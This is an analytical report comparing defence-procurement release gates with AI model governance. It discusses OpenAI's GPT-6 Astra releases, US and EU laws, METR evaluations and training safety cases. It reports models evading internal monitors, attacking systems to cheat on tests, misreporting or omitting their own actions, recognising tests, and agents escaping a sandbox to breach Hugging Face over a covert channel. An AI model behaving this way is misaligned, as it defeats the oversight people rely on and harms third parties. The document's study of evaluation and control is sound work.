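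OpenAI kept its rule that risky models must have safeguards before release, but competition can weaken that rule too. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it discloses the change publicly. The framework sets thresholds that trigger specific safeguards, while Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can take account of more kinds of evidence, but outsiders may find it harder to tell when the company has broken a commitment.

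### GPT-6 Astra: a release with restrictions

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

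OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to build attacks from known flaws, and it scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on the new version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it built an attack that broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page.

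This is strong evidence of ability, because a working attack proves that the model can build one. OpenAI's evidence for its safeguards is weaker. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. Other safeguards, such as the systems that screen requests and the later review of suspicious accounts, would have had to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

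OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest tasks from that test, with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card, its published safety report, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to the card, Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to.

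OpenAI restricted both development and release. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and restarted the largest run on 28 August under new security rules. Staff could not use the model widely until it had passed alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at release, ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but not with creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems.

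The restricted release resembles a small first production run, since a few customers try the riskiest functions before many more get them. But OpenAI can change the restrictions for all customers at once, whereas an army has to recall and repair each weapon. OpenAI also has to rely on software to recognise an attacker who poses as an ordinary user, while an army knows where its first 50 missiles are.

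OpenAI judged all this evidence itself. The system card lists AISI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, as outside evaluators of Astra's alignment, and AISI also examined how well people could monitor the model, but neither can block a release. Other outsiders can read the scores but have trouble checking them, because OpenAI's new V8 test is internal and the published results come from a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary customers use.

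An outside check of the capability rating appeared about three months after the release. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the model had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. According to the Guardian's report, relayed in УНІАН's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt, while earlier OpenAI models had never succeeded. The result supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as unusually dangerous, but the test did not measure whether the safeguards work, because AISI ran it with the models' cyber protections switched off.

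### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it gave a false account of its actions, and did so more often than the version already on sale. It also started tasks without asking the user and tried to reach outside tools when this might not have been safe (InfoCity, 2026, *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности*).

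OpenAI's stated reasons were about the model's behaviour, not a newly crossed capability threshold, so the company's published thresholds do not seem to have decided the matter. The decision shows that a developer's internal gate can stop a valuable product, even weeks before a planned launch. But neither Rai nor InfoCity gives a failure rate or the level the model had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether a less cautious manager could have approved it.

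Holding the model back also cost OpenAI less than stopping a weapon in production would cost a defence programme. OpenAI had no units to scrap and planned to train the underlying model further, which is comparable to repairing a prototype. It still lost sales and development time, which may matter as much to a company under pressure from rivals as a lost budget does to a programme manager.

The replacement came 50 days later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. These circumstances gave the decision-makers strong reasons not to wait much longer, though they don't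 show that commercial pressure set the date.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than the September model. In a test with recent V8 and Chrome flaws, it ran its own code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Irregular, an outside firm, found that the model could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though it failed the 15 hardest challenges. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, meaning it could contribute substantially to building better AI. Before expanding its use inside the company, OpenAI set up Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

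The new version omits obstacles it encountered from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra does, and a similar weakness contributed to the failure of GPT-6.1. In early tests it was also less resistant to attempts to get round its rules, and OpenAI then adjusted the model's refusals. The company also tightened the default limits on cyber requests, which it admits makes the model less useful for some legitimate security work.

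OpenAI may have had good grounds to treat the two cases differently. Failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than lying about an action. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Thezvi objects that similar scores may hide a decline, because the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Without a published pass mark, readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard changed.

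### Which duties are law

US law bars a major weapon from full-rate production until an independent test director has reported on it. Developers of general-purpose AI models face no equivalent federal rule. The laws that apply to them mostly require companies to assess their own risks, publish their plans and report accidents. The table covers the main laws and the voluntary White House accord.

| Measure | Status | Main duties | Can it stop a release? |
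|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Law | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Not by prior approval, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Law, but main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Assess the system against the legal requirements before sale | Yes, if the system does not meet them |
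| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audit, oversight by a board committee | No |

The EU has the strongest powers of these. A developer doesn't need a licence to release a general-purpose model there. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is a gate on continued use. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they have judged its serious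 risks acceptable, so here too the developer makes the first judgement. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems built only for military purposes.

California's SB 53 gives some legal force to developers' own policies. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A company could therefore break the law by releasing a model in breach of its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the changes. The law offers little protection if a developer drops a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

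New York nearly went further and created a legal gate on release. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would still have made the first assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The final version requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Reporting helps officials respond to harm and may make companies more careful, but it happens only after something has gone wrong.

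The White House has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government can examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed a one-page accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and assign a board committee to oversee the results.

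Outside auditors could reduce the problem of companies judging their own evidence. But according to *Trump's AI Accord*, published by Mondaq, the accord sets no technical standards for the audits and has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. Its auditors would check whether a company's controls work as intended. This wouldn't establish that a model is safe to release, because a control could work as intended and still be too weak.

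The companies have since agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire auditors and form internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the companies set these deadlines. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Even a binding accord would not stop a release unless it specified which audit findings should block one and gave someone outside the company the power to enforce the block.

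## Which parts of the defence approach carry over to AI?

Defence officials require approval for production because a mistake becomes expensive once a factory has repeated it in hundreds of weapons. An AI developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing. The developer's mistakes become serious at other points, such as when it publishes the model's files, connects the model to other systems or, in some cases, starts to test it.

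### What a developer can take back

A developer that hosts a model runs it on computers it controls and gives customers access over the internet, so it can correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives hosting a model and publishing its weights as examples of different degrees of deployment. Companies also commit money to data centres before the models that will run in them exist.

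The rule for weapons was to wait if p × d × n × r > B. Here p is the chance of a flaw, d the chance that the remaining tests find it, n the number of units built before the tests end, r the cost of repairing each one, and B the benefit of going early. For a hosted model, n can be the number of customers. The numbers below are invented, and B is $50 million in every case.

| Early commitment | p | d | n | r | Expected loss avoided by waiting |
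|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, repair cost only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 million customers | $1 | $0.1 million |
| Hosted model, including harm to customers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 million customers | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Published weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 release | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Data centre | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 site | $2 billion | $40 million |

If repair costs were the only concern, the developer should release the hosted model early, because a correction costs about $1 million in total and would cost much the same with ten times as many customers. But a correction does not recover stolen money or make leaked medical records private again. If the flaw does an average of $1,000 of harm per customer before the developer corrects it, waiting is better. Most of that harm falls on other people, so a developer that counts only its own costs will release too soon. The defence argument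 about retrofits therefore hardly applies to hosted models, but the argument for a gate on use applies in full.

For published weights, r is the whole loss, because the developer cannot repair the copies. It can publish a better version, but people who want to misuse the old one will keep it. A small first run is also impossible, since one download is enough to spread the model. The $5 billion is a guess, and nobody has good data for a better one. The developer can, however, host the model for some months first and release the weights later if use reveals nothing serious. The strictest release gate belongs before publication. A hosted model also needs strong security, because stolen weights are just as hard to recall.

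Building a data centre is a production commitment in the ordinary sense, but the likely problem is that the planned model sells badly. The owner could then run other models there and lose only part of the investment. Delaying construction would also teach the company little, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A gate at this stage would therefore mainly protect investors. However, the commitment can still weaken later gates, because a company with an expensive data centre to pay for has a reason to judge a doubtful test result leniently, as does a contractor with an idle production line.

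### What a passed test means

A requirement for a missile can state which targets it must hit, at what range and in what weather, and testers can check each condition. Safety cases also depend on specified conditions of use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A general-purpose model has no single context of use, because one customer may use it to draft letters and another to write software for a power station.

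Operational testing carries over well when a buyer chooses one use for an AI model, because the buyer can then test it in the setting where it will be used. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records can test it on its own records, with its own doctors, and set an error rate it will accept. Operational testing works poorly for a developer deciding whether to release a model to everyone.

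Developers and outside testers therefore also measure general abilities. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of such a curve is

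P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The model then has an 80 per cent chance on a four-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. A weapon buyer would care about the second figure. METR does not report it, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

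In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all the tasks leaves too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The measure had therefore become least informative for the strongest models, which need the strictest gates.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such tasks extend the range of the tests, but people have to judge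 the answers, which is slower than automatic scoring and leaves more room for disagreement.

Even within the range of its earlier tasks, METR's figures were rough. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 per cent. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be about 11 hours, or as little as 6.4. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going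 from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Critics disagree about whether tests overstate or understate what AI models can do. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real research. METR accepts that its original tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But a test can also understate an ability if the testers give the model poor tools or too little time. An overestimate disappoints a customer who wants the model to do a job, whereas an underestimate of a dangerous ability can let the model through a safety gate.

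Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A missile cannot recognise one, although its makers may have prepared it with special care. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress.

More trials would not solve the problem. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about three cases in 1,000. At 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to 30,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the trials. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a million more passes will be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

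### When harm comes before release

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests of several OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and hundreds eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A release gate could not have prevented the attack, because this model would never have reached one.

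OpenAI could have acted sooner. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

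Weapon tests can be dangerous too, but testers can clear the range and keep the prototype inside it. The rule for waiting takes this for granted and treats the remaining tests as harmless. If T is the expected harm from the tests themselves, waiting is better only when

p × d × n × r > B + T

T is small for a missile tested on an empty range, but for a model that can break into other companies' computers, it may be larger than everything else in the formula. The developer of such a model has to lower T before testing, by isolating the model better and watching what it does. If the developer skipped the tests instead, it would release a dangerous model without knowing the model was dangerous.

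A gate on release alone could also encourage developers to keep their strongest models for internal use. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration METR found. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high, but a developer clearly gets some benefit from a model before selling it. OpenAI's rules for Critical models apply during development, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under Californian and EU law, applies to internal use in only some cases.

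### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a much earlier gate in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well. OpenAI wants the documents eventually to amount to full safety cases.

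卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team explains how it has checked the tasks and scoring, how it isolates the model and how it will monitor the run. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm. OpenAI also plans to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

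Parts of this address faults that Walker described in weapon programmes. The manager who promised a weapon's cost and date had usually left before the results came in, whereas OpenAI wants the leader of a training run to answer personally for the safety case and for any incident. A compulsory dissenting report also makes it harder for a team to avoid looking for bad news. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the finished model, and auditors can check the safety case but cannot stop the run.

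The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers. OpenAI described wider controls in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before employees can use it and another before customers can. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, and that the Control Room system can stop a task within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the frontier research models.

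OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). While the company held back its largest planned training run, it used smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This resembles building a prototype before placing a production order, but a larger run may produce abilities that did not appear in the smaller ones.

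OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient case for far more advanced systems. He is uneasy about relying on a list of risks, which offers little protection against risks nobody thought to include. He would also count an attempt to break out as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model, and the next safeguard may fail.

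A gate before development carries over from defence to AI, but partly for a different reason. GAO wants to keep a government from paying for a weapon built around immature parts. An AI gate also has to protect outsiders from a model that is still in training, so the evidence required should cover the test environment as well as the model.

### Fast replacement and no single buyer

Readiness scores for weapons go out of date within one to six months, and AI evaluations can go out of date even sooner. OpenAI was preparing to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month, which thezvi considered too fast. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation. Its study of Anthropic found that the company's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index, but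 if the trend is even roughly right, a hard test may become easy within a year.

The defence rule that a changed weapon needs new tests makes sense for AI too, but a developer cannot repeat a two-year test programme for every version. It needs to have the tests, testers and pass marks ready before the next model arrives. It could also run a short set of tests on every update and a longer set whenever a model's abilities or permissions change substantially.

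The power to withhold payment hardly carries over. The Pentagon could put pressure on Lockheed Martin by refusing new F-35s, but an AI developer sells to millions of people and can release a model even if one large customer refuses it. Governments can still set conditions for the models they buy, but they could hold back a public release only through a law or an agreement that binds the developers.

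Without one, careful companies may lose business to others. OpenAI said that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The formula also overstates the benefit of waiting if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. But rivals do not always rush, as Anthropic delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

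OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards under which every company would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models exceed an agreed level of ability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities q₁ to q_N, then

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N)^(−1/N)

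A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Calculating perplexity is easier than judging how dangerous a model is. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different companies are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep its model's perplexity above an agreed minimum while the model became much better at cyberattacks. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

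The proposal does not say who would enforce the levels. In a separate post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argues that international standards could define what counts as high-quality evidence. Agreed definitions would be useful even before anyone can enforce them, because they would make it harder for a company to lower its own pass mark unnoticed.

### Readiness levels, staged access and outside evaluators

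Engineers have already adapted readiness levels to machine learning. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) sets out ten levels, from 0 for first principles to 9 for deployment. Before work moves up a level, the team reviews it and records its purpose, data, tests and known limits on a card. The team can also send work back to an earlier level, which suits machine learning because new data often show that problems that looked solved are not.

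The scale works best for a component with a definite job. If the seeker in the anti-drone missile uses a trained model to pick out drones, an army could ask for tests with real camera images, then on a vehicle, then in flight. If engineers retrain the seeker to recognise a new type of drone, its rating should drop a few levels until they have repeated the relevant tests. A general-purpose model has no definite job, and a high score would only mean that it was ready to use. It might still be dangerous if a criminal used it. OpenAI also moves models up in steps, from research to employee use to customer use, but at each step it reviews whether the safeguards are strong enough for the wider group of users.

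Staged access is the nearest counterpart to low-rate production. A developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens and then admits more people. As with an early weapon order, the limit on n protects against a wrong estimate of p. That limit can gradually rise, as it did for the Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile, so a developer should publish it in advance and have someone outside the product team approve any increase.

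The first users also have to resemble the later ones. Soldiers in an operational test are much like the soldiers who will receive the weapon, but an AI developer often starts with customers it has checked, who are the least likely to attempt an attack. Their experience can reveal accidents and poor performance, but little about misuse. The developer therefore has to hire skilled people to attack the safeguards, and assume that outsiders will find weaknesses those people missed.

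Independent evaluation carries over most directly, because AI companies and weapon programmes both have reasons to judge their own work favourably. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

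OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Thezvi argues that Apollo's access falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to let evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees.

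Full-rate production of a major US weapon has to wait for the test director's report, but OpenAI's evaluators have no comparable power over a release. The company can also limit what they investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face case, although the behaviour had emerged in May. The two organisations could explain the attack in detail in their 91-page report, but they could not fully test the company's account of how it came about.

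Qualified staff are scarce as well. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has money, according to Business Standard. A law requiring independent approval now could create a queue or push companies towards less knowledgeable auditors. The cuts at the Pentagon's test office pose the same problem, because a legal duty to evaluate achieves little without staff who can carry it out.

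### Can use replace tests?

Supporters of gradual deployment argue that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, so developers should release improvements in small steps and learn from each. OpenAI (2025) named this "iterative deployment" as one basis of its Preparedness Framework. The company earns money from releases, but critics also accept part of the argument. Thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no tester, however skilled, can uncover everything a model can do the way the internet will after release.

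Limited release is more likely than testing to reveal rare faults because it can involve many more conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, while a limited release with three million has about a 95 per cent chance. The blood clots caused by the Johnson & Johnson vaccine were similarly discovered once the vaccine was in use. Supporters of earlier release add that long delays make the eventual step larger, so users and the people who defend computer systems have more to adjust to at once.

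The argument works if the first cases of harm are visible, limited and possible to correct. Doctors could see the clots, but a developer may never learn that someone used its model to steal data quietly. It also can't reverse the release of published weights, and limiting access to a small group of users doesn't make a model less capable. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, the developer would learn about the flaw too late to prevent those deaths.

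Sceptics of evaluations start from the same weakness in tests but conclude, more cautiously, that no set of passed tests can establish that a very capable model is safe. A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry it out, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers prompted it badly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. If the model can also recognise tests, good behaviour during them is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

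Defenders of evaluations can reply that no test proves a missile safe either. Officials ask whether the evidence is good enough for a stated use, and they leave a margin for error. A developer can do the same by setting its threshold well below a dangerous level of ability. If a model fails at much easier steps, even when skilled testers give it good tools, it is unlikely to manage a whole attack. The developer can also rely on safeguards that work whether or not the model behaves well, such as cutting off its internet access.

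This reply is convincing for weak models and less so for strong ones. Once a model passes the hardest available tests of a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable, and has to show that its safeguards will hold. Attackers will keep looking for ways around them after the tests end. Gradual release can then provide evidence about ordinary faults, and the developer can expand access as that evidence builds up. But where the harm would be irreversible, the developer needs convincing evidence before giving the first user access, and sometimes before continuing training.
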